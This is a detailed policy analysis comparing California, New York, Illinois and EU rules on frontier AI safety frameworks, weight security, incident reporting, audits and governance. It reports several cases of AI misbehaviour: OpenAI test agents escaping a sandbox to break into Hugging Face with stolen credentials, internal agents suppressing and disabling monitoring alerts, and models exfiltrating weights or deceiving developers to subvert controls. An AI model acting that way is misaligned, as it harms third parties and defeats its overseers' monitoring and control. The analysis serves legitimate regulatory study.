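Both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests and limit which officials can read them. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the DFS office may pass them to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. California's statute expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports and reports from employees, but does not mention the summaries. California's Attorney General might therefore not see a summary that contradicted a company's published framework unless he obtained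 it in an investigation. (New York's exemption also contains what looks like a drafting slip, because it refers to reports under section 1421 when the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read past it.)

### Whether the EU rules cover a model that never goes on the market

The Code often mentions internal use. A signatory's framework must take account of the models the company is developing or using, as well as those it sells, and the glossary from Samwald and colleagues defines use as use "by the Signatory or other actors". The duty not to proceed in Measure 4.2 also covers use. Under Measure 7.1, the Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

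The EU Code ties the full risk assessment to release, and until then a signatory can usually rely on the lighter evaluations at its trigger points. A company that used a model internally from January and released it in July could probably wait until June to do the full assessment, as long as it had some reasonable basis in January for judging the risks acceptable.

It is harder to tell whether the Code covers a model that never goes on the market, because the Code cannot extend the AI Act. The Code defines a "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, a category that comes from the Act. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Pistillo calls it an open question whether placing a model on the market includes using it internally.

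Several provisions of the EU AI Act suggest that it doesn't cover purely internal use. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, and Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Under Recital 97, in a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duties should also not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

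The case for covering internal use starts from the definition of making a model available on the market, which is supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Pistillo argues that a company could do this by supplying an AI system for use in its own business. He points to the EU's deforestation regulation, which uses the same phrase about commercial activity and includes goods for use in a trader's own business.

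The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this reading some official support. As Pistillo points out, they list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

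Recital 97 may offer the best argument for coverage. Right after the exemption for internal processes, it states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This seems to remove the exemption for the models that the Code covers. However, a recital helps to interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself. A company could also argue that a model outside the Act's definition is not a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

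Pistillo tries to reconcile these provisions. On his reading, the Act could apply once a company deploys an AI system internally, including a system built on a general-purpose model, unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. Work before internal deployment would arguably stay outside the Act.

The result would then depend on how the company uses the model. If the model helps to run a paid chatbot service or screens job applicants, the company would have trouble calling this use purely internal. The company would have a better claim to an exemption if the model only helps researchers design later models, although many safety researchers worry most about this use. Location might matter too. A company that let only its San Francisco staff use the model could argue that it had supplied nothing in the EU, but this would be harder to argue if staff in a European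 office also used it.

The American statutes are clearer on this point because item 10 explicitly covers internal use, whether or not the model is sold. California may therefore have a firmer legal basis than the AI Office for questioning developers about models they never release.

### Protecting model weights

Item 7 in both state laws covers the practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", but it sets no level of protection. A framework could cover the topic by describing defences that would stop a curious employee but not a professional criminal group.

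Commitment 6 of the Code requires a signatory to define a Security Goal, which names the attackers that its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and what the Code calls non-state external threats. The glossary describes the latter as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company.

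The Code requires the Security Goal to cover "other expected threat actors" and to take account of what the company's models can do. It does not name foreign intelligence services, but a company whose model could attack power grids would find it hard to justify a Security Goal that left out theft by governments.

The company must then meet its goal with the measures in Appendix 4 or equivalents. Besides the encryption and access checks already described, the appendix's measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, background checks on people with access to them, and regular attempts by the company's own testers to break in.

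One listed method, limiting the rate at which data can leave a system, shows how a simple measure can help. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, so a full copy is 2 × 10^12 bytes. If a thief can send out 10 million bytes per second, the theft takes

2 × 10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 2 × 10^5 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

If the company limits the connection to 100,000 bytes per second, the same theft takes 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 231 days, which gives the security team far more time to notice it. The limit would not help against a thief who could walk out with a disk, so Appendix 4 also calls for restrictions on physical access.

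The Code also treats AI models as possible insider threats. A signatory must guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company or sabotaging training, for instance by running it in an isolated environment with limited access to other systems (a sandbox). The American wording is less clear, because a model is not obviously a "party". A developer could still cover the danger under item 10.

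Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The duty also ends when the company publishes or securely deletes the weights.

### Which events count as incidents

Item 8 requires an American framework to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework might state who investigates a warning, who can shut a model down and who contacts the authorities. Commitment 9 of the Code is more specific. Signatories must look for serious incidents in their own records and in outside sources such as police reports, news coverage and research papers. They must also make it easier for users and other companies to report problems, and keep the relevant records for at least five years.

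California and New York define a critical safety incident identically, as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

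This definition leaves out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that could help design nerve agents, the developer would not have to report the theft in either state until somebody was hurt, when the warning would be much less useful.

The Code's reporting categories include the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is injured, as well as cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure and serious harm to mental health. These categories don't fully match the AI Act. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and does not list cybersecurity breaches separately. A company could therefore argue that a breach with no serious consequences is not a serious incident under the Act, even though the Code sets a deadline for reporting breaches.

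| Regime | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| California and New York | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovering this, to a suitable authority such as the police |
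| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The EU deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and they apply even if it only suspects involvement with reasonable likelihood. Suppose a company has good reason on the morning of 1 March 2027 to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, but its review committee does not confirm this until 8 March. The sensible reading of New York's law is that the report is due by the morning of 4 March, since the law's reference to reasonable belief would have little effect if the company could wait for its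 committee. In California, the same company would have until 16 March if it discovered the incident on 1 March.

The first American report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. The EU report must also cover the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then updates the EU report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution.

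### The Hugging Face intrusion

A hard case for these definitions arose in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI as saying it was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their refusals reduced. OpenAI announced the agents' involvement on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

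Most of California's definition does not seem to fit. The press accounts mention no deaths or injuries, which rules out the categories for loss of control and for access to weights, and no damage approaching $1 billion. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also objected to calling the incident a loss of control, because the models were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them. Her point about the task is fair, but the models pursued it in a place OpenAI had tried to keep them out of.

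Deception is the most plausible category. The exception for evaluations probably would not protect OpenAI, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, not deception. The state could also argue that an unsupervised attack on another company demonstrated an increased risk of a catastrophic attack. But it would have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Exploiting a flaw in a sandbox is not obviously deception, and using stolen credentials against Hugging Face deceives Hugging Face, not OpenAI. If the category did apply, OpenAI's report was due by 5 August at the latest, 15 days after its announcement.

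A later discovery may fit the reporting requirement better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would have had to report this if the agents did it deceptively, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk.

New York's law was not yet in force when any of these events happened. If a similar intrusion happened under it, the same uncertainty about deception would arise, and the deadline would be much shorter.

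The Code applies more easily to the intrusion. California's complaint, quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), calls the intrusion a "cyberattack", which the Code puts in its five-day reporting category. On that reading, OpenAI had to report to the AI Office by 26 July at the latest. OpenAI could argue that the breach did not cause harm serious enough to meet the AI Act's definition, or that the Act excludes testing before release. The second argument would be stronger for the unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the Code counts versions with few safeguards as part of the same model. Even a near miss can require a signatory to reassess its framework and update its Model Report.

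On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion and other incidents. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes only two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. No court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI did not say in that statement whether it had filed a critical safety incident report.

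IBTimes UK also reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 required OpenAI to report to OES only those cases that injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or involved the kind of deception the law covers.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would remove the doubt about whether testing counts as internal use. But it would not require developers to report such conduct unless legislators also widened the definition of a critical safety incident.

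The European Commission has asked OpenAI about recent safety incidents, but its questions do not show that OpenAI missed a deadline. The public may never learn whether OpenAI reported the intrusion to California. The state exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the annual reports that OES must produce from January 2027 will contain only anonymized, aggregated information.

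## Assessment by outside parties

"Third-party assessment" can refer to three jobs. An outside evaluator tests a model, for instance by trying to get it to help with a biological weapon. A security reviewer tests the company's defences, perhaps by trying to steal the model's weights. An auditor reads the company's records and interviews its staff to check whether the company follows its own framework. A model could pass every outside test even if its developer had skipped half the steps in its framework.

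SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code do not require an audit of this kind. Illinois, which enacted a similar law in July 2026, will require one from 2028.

| | California and New York | EU Code | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the model | The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties | Required for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | The same as California |
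| Reviewing security | No separate rule | Required if the company's own expertise is inadequate | No separate rule |
| Auditing compliance with the framework | Not required | External assurance "as appropriate" | Required every year |

### Whether a framework can say "none"

Item 5 of the American lists requires a framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test whether its mitigations work. It does not set a minimum number of third parties or a minimum level of access for them, and it does not require them to be independent. A consultant who earned most of her income from the developer would still be a third party in the ordinary sense.

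In California, a framework could probably state that the company uses no third parties. "Our own specialists assess every model, and we do not use outside evaluators" describes an approach, and nothing else in the section Public.Law reproduces requires the company to hire outside evaluators. The Attorney General could argue that the words "using third parties" imply some use, but the statute's definition of a framework does not mention outsiders.

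The rules on transparency reports support this reading. For each new frontier model, a large frontier developer must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and it can report that none were.

A single sentence would be riskier in New York, where the company must describe in detail how it handles outside assessment. It would probably have to explain why its own staff are enough and what would lead it to bring in outsiders. If it explained its reasons fully, it could probably still lawfully refuse to use them.

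The transparency report at least makes the refusal public each time the company releases a model. It can also reveal a broken promise, for example if the company commits in its framework to outside biological testing of every new model but lists none in its next report. A vague report is less useful, because "External experts contributed to our testing" could mean three months with the model or one phone call. The duty to state the extent of outside involvement should rule out such a sentence, but the statute does not require specifics such as the hours spent, the version tested or who paid.

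### Outside evaluation before release in the EU

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent external evaluators, in addition to the company's own team, to test the model for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies.

One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. There must also be no other known reason to expect more risk. A smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model would often qualify. Because the exception applies to each risk separately, a new flagship that is better at hacking than its predecessor but no better at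 biology might need outside evaluation only for cyber offence.

The other exception applies when a company fails to find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company can release the model without them, but it must treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny might offer terms that nobody would accept, but it would then have to justify the outcome in its Model Report, and the AI Office could question that justification.

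Companies need to plan outside evaluations well before release. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If a company plans to release a model on Monday 28 June 2027, and allows 20 business days for a public call for evaluators and another 20 for testing, it must open the call by Monday 3 May. This schedule ignores public holidays, assumes that the company appoints an evaluator the day the call closes, and leaves no time to fix any problems the evaluator finds.

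The company must give evaluators adequate computing power, information and access. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission, because it could otherwise learn the questions and train its next model to pass.

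The Code's definition of "independent external" excludes anyone with "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory. The Code does not specify when a fee creates financial dependence, though 5% of an evaluator's income is presumably too little and 80% is probably enough.

The Model Report must explain whether and how the external evaluators' input affected the decision to proceed, and include any reports the evaluators have made available. It must also describe the access and resources they received, unless they give the AI Office that information themselves. The office could therefore learn, for example, that an evaluator had only three days with a heavily filtered version of the model. A company can still release a model despite a critical report if it can justify its view that the risks are acceptable.

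### Access and protection after release

Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, covers models already on the market. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to its most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must also provide both versions' chains of thought where they exist. The signatory publishes criteria for choosing among applicants, so researchers can apply without an invitation. The exception for similarly safe models also applies to this measure.

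The company also promises not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators, such as suing them or closing their accounts, in retaliation for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

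SB 53's rules on frameworks and transparency reports give outside researchers no right of access or protection. A California developer could choose its evaluators, forbid them by contract from publishing, and still report truthfully that they took part.

### Security reviews and external assurance

The Code's rule on outside security reviews is weaker. Appendix 4.5 calls for regular independent reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a large company with its own team of skilled hackers may conclude it needs none. The appendix also provides for bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report security flaws), but only for systems the public can reach.

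The Code's closest provision to an audit requirement is Measure 8.1, under which a signatory is to give its board, or a similar body, internal "and, as appropriate, external" assurance that its risk processes are adequate. Third-party auditors are among those who may provide it, but only "if available". The AI Office might argue that a particular company needed an outside auditor, for example after it had repeatedly broken its own framework, but the measure creates no general duty to use one. The Code also requires a regular check on whether a signatory has followed its framework, but under Measure 1.3 the signatory carries out that check itself.

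### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, published by the Illinois General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and the ten matters a framework must address. It adds an annual audit, which has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

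The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which includes the transparency reports, the ban on misleading statements and the duty to comply with the framework. The audit's stated scope does not include the duty to report incidents to the state, which is in section 15, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general.

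If a company promised outside testers three weeks with a new model but gave them only one week, an Illinois auditor could discover this from the testers' contracts and the access logs. The audit report must describe and explain any material deviation and include any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

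Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

Illinois's law requires both item 5 and an audit, so its legislators evidently did not think item 5 already required one. An earlier text of the bill would have let developers comply by following a federal rule instead, but only if that rule required equivalent audits.

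Illinois would learn from the audit whether a company keeps its promises, but not whether those promises are adequate. The prospect of an audit gives companies another reason to make their promises vague.

### California's new rules for auditors

Two bills that became law in California on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them.

SB 813, in the text from GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The organizations may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls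 the scheme voluntary, and under the statute no developer has to use one of these organizations. A developer might still want to, because an audit under the agency's standards counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues the developer over harm from its AI.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses "covered AI audit" to mean an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, which would presumably include SB 53. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client while auditing it, or audit a company if an interest or relationship would be expected to impair their objectivity. The public will be able to report misconduct through the registry.

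California is therefore preparing a supply of auditors before deciding whether to require audits. Illinois has already required them, and its audits could begin a year before California's registration rule takes effect.

### The case for mandatory audits

The main argument for an annual audit is that the state would no longer have to rely on whistleblowers and accidents to learn whether a company follows its framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting risk processes to showing that they work "as intended", and compares it with audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. An audit also helps careful companies, because a rival can no longer get the same credit by publishing a good framework and ignoring it.

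Voluntary scrutiny grew quickly in the autumn of 2026, after models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has said the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and question staff. This could reveal what testing a finished model cannot, such as whether a training method had encouraged the behaviour behind an incident.

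On 29 September, executives from six companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for embedded evaluators' access, reporting or funding. A developer that leaves the pledge out of its framework could restrict an evaluator's access after an unfavourable finding without violating the framework.

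A dispute at OpenAI shows how easily outside assessment can be weakened. In October, the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn much less from them, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

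### Objections to mandatory audits

There may not be enough auditors. CNBC describes the leading evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, as small groups that are mostly nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". A legal duty to buy audits would help create one, though perhaps not by 2028. Illinois lets auditors contract with specialists in frontier safety instead of employing them, so accounting firms could enter the market.

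A second difficulty is that outside evaluators have no uniform set of rules, as NPR found. Illinois nonetheless requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who helped draft the EU Code, told NPR that evaluations were becoming less accurate as AI systems grew more complex: "It's a mess." Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said it was very hard to learn much from a test beyond the specific setting in which researchers ran it.

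These are serious problems for anyone who wants an auditor to certify that a model is safe. They matter less for a compliance audit, because an auditor can check whether testers had the three weeks they were promised without knowing how well the tests predict real behaviour. But if a developer promises something like "state-of-the-art evaluations" in its framework, the auditor must judge the science to check compliance.

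Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, though Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Tom's Guide notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against embedding firms that do other significant business with the lab.

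The existing legal tests might not exclude Accenture. Illinois's Act does not define "financial interest", which could mean only shares and loans or could include a joint business. The EU Code's test is partly about dependence, and Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic. A small nonprofit that earned half its income from testing Anthropic's models might look more dependent, even if it had no other business with the company. A better rule would limit both the share of income an auditor can get from one developer and the other work it can do for that developer. The developer would still choose its own auditor, and Illinois does not stop it from switching to a more lenient one the next year.

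Trade groups have also warned about liability and the effect on open-source work, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* from the news aggregator Particle News.

An auditor who can read everything could leak it, including descriptions of how a company protects its model weights, which would be valuable to a thief. Illinois lets developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read documents on company premises. These precautions seem reasonable for weight security, but a developer could also use them to make an ordinary audit slow and hard to document.

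## Internal governance, standards and revision of the framework

If outside evaluators find a problem, someone inside the company has to be able to stop the launch. The American statutes let the developer decide who that person is and what powers they have. The EU Code goes into much more detail.

### Who answers for the framework

Item 9 of the American lists covers "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" but doesn't specify any practices. In California, a framework could probably meet it by stating that the chief executive is responsible for the framework and that a safety team reports to her every month. The board need not take part, and the company could instead give responsibility to the executive in charge of selling the model. New York also lets developers choose almost any arrangement, but it requires more detail, so a developer there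 would probably have to explain who can block a release and who settles a disagreement with the head of product.

The word "ensure" sets a low minimum for governance practices. If a company's only practice were a yearly email asking staff to read the framework, the Attorney General could argue that this could not ensure that staff follow it.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 "vague" on both governance and accountability, one step above "absent", mainly because the law creates no dedicated regulator and requires no independent audit. The low ratings therefore have more to do with outside supervision than with item 9. The analysis also concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". That is too strong for the framework as a whole, because a developer must comply with what it publishes, but it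 is about right for item 9, because the law allows a company to intend very little.

The EU Code's Commitment 8 divides the work into four responsibilities. It also describes an arrangement that is presumed adequate if it suits the risks of the company's models. The table shows this arrangement for a large company, based on the text from Samwald and colleagues.

| Responsibility | The work | Who does it |
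|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing the company's risk processes | A committee of the board, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or product development, helped by managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking the risk processes, and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, with no responsibility for research or products |
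| Assurance | Telling the board or council whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

Banks have long divided risk management in a similar way. The executives who create the risk have to manage it because they make the daily decisions, but they also want to launch the product, so the Code assigns monitoring to someone whose job does not depend on the launch. A smaller company can put one board member in charge of oversight, and the executive who monitors risks can have other duties.

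A signatory can use a different arrangement that suits its structure, but it then loses the presumption and may have to defend its choice to the AI Office.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of implementing the policy, approving decisions about models and handling reports that staff have broken the rules. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

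This would easily satisfy item 9. It is less clear that it would earn the Code's presumption, because the policy does not bar the officer from also running research or product development. (Anthropic's EU framework may divide the work differently.)

If the executive who acts as monitor is kept away from research, they may not notice that a test result looks wrong, or may depend on researchers to explain it. The separation works only if the monitor has good technical staff and full access to the results.

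### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires management to oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. Computing power is the least obvious of these. A risk team might need thousands of chips for several weeks to bring out a model's full abilities, while the product team wants the same chips for customers. Without them, the risk team would have to settle for quick tests, even if it had plenty of formal authority.

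The Code sets no minimum budget, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lists resources among the required contents of a framework. A company that cut its testing team from forty people to four would not obviously breach SB 53, unless its framework had promised a certain number of staff or the remaining staff could no longer do what the framework described.

Measure 8.3 requires a signatory to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples of evidence include:

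- leaders who explain the framework to staff;
- room to challenge decisions about risk;
- incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns;
- reporting channels that people use and managers act on;
- no retaliation against people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

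These are indicators, so a company can lack one or two and still comply. Some would also be easy to fake. A company can send every employee a whistleblower policy and still mistreat anyone who uses it. The survey is probably the most useful item, because a sudden fall in the share of staff who feel able to object would be hard to explain away.

The last indicator appears to cover only information given to competent authorities, so it might not help employees like the two OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, who linked their dismissal to how they had communicated with outside evaluators. If their account is right, the indicator about challenging decisions would fit their complaint better.

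Measure 1.1 does not list resources or culture among the framework's contents, but METR's sample framework gives each its own heading. That seems sensible, since the chapter has measures on both and an official would probably ask about them.

### Whether a developer must adopt any standard

Item 1 of the American lists covers "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework. A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, and companies can usually choose whether to follow it.

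Developers only have to describe their approach to standards, and neither statute names a standard, although the wording seems to imply that a developer will incorporate something. In California, a company could probably state in its framework that it had reviewed the main standards, found them too general for catastrophic risk and adopted none. In New York, it would probably have to name the standards and give its reasons.

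SB 53's section on transparency reports supports this reading. In the Public.Law text, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in their disclosures. California's legislators evidently did not want to make best practice a general duty. New York's legislators left this provision out, which probably makes no difference because they did not replace it with a requirement.

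A standard matters more once a company commits to it in its framework. A company that writes "we conform to ISO/IEC 27001", an international standard for information security, has to keep conforming. If it writes instead that its security is "informed by" the standard, the state would have much less to enforce.

The Code often requires signatories to reach the state of the art, meaning the forefront of the field. An American developer need only discuss "industry-consensus best practices", a lower standard that is close to what the Code's glossary calls best practice.

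Suppose every large developer checks a random 1% of the commands its AI agents run, and a university group then publishes a method that catches three times as many dangerous commands at the same cost. In California, a developer could still describe the 1% check as the industry's consensus. A signatory to the Code would have to consider the new method and would need a good reason to keep the old one.

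The difference also matters if the whole industry becomes less careful, because a standard based on consensus among companies can then weaken, while one based on the forefront of research does not. Companies and the AI Office may still disagree about where that forefront lies.

The Code's opening recitals add that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the chapter. A security standard might help a signatory show that it controls access to model weights, but the signatory would still have to show that its acceptance criteria were adequate.

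### The standards available

Standards bodies have written a good deal about managing AI in general and much less about catastrophic risk. These are the most likely candidates for item 1:

| Body | Main documents | Relevance to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, which publish international standards | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on managing AI within an organization | Low: it is for any organization that makes or uses AI |
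| NIST, the American government's standards agency | AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a companion profile on generative AI (2024), and draft guidance on misuse of powerful models (second draft, January 2025) | Mixed: the main framework is general, but the draft deals directly with weapons and cyberattacks |
| The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST | Evaluations of particular models | High, but an evaluation is not a standard |
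| CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards | Standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems | Low: they concern uses such as hiring software |
| Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers | Technical reports on capability tests, thresholds and safeguards | High, but the developers write them |

ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires an organization to adopt an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks and audit itself, and an outside body can certify that it has done so. Anthropic holds such a certificate, and the standard overlaps usefully with item 9. But the standard contains no test of whether a model can help with biological weapons and sets no capability level at which a company should act, so a company with weak thresholds could in principle hold the same certificate.

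Some of the most specific criteria come from outside the standards bodies. The research institute RAND has defined a scale of security levels for protecting model weights, and Anthropic's recommendations for the industry use the fourth level, which is meant to stop theft by governments. Anthropic also describes its own policy as "a model for industry-wide safety standards". Such documents can become best practice if enough companies copy them, but a few developers would then have largely written the standard that others use to judge them.

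A harmonized European standard could eventually replace the Code. Article 55 of the AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice until such a standard covers their duties. Following the standard would then give them a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not. The standards for high-risk systems do not cover these duties.

Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues against rigid government-imposed standards because model evaluation methods go out of date within months. That objection is weaker for governance standards, since a rule that the person checking the risks should not also run the product launch would probably still make sense in ten years.

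### Rules for changing a framework

California and New York both require a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither statute defines "material", requires the justification to be convincing, or stops a company from weakening its commitments.

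The Code requires a company to assess its framework at least every 12 months, starting when it places its model on the market. The company must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Serious incidents and near misses can provide such grounds, even if they involve similar models from other companies. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a rival with a similar model and similar test environments might have had to reassess its own framework.

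| | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |
| Earlier review | Only if the framework's own triggers require it | If there are reasonable grounds to doubt adequacy or adherence |
| What the review covers | Not specified | Whether the framework suits the risks now and over the next 12 months, and whether the company has followed it |
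| Record of changes | A published justification for material changes | A changelog for every update, with reasons, a version number and a date |
| Who receives the new version | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days of confirmation |

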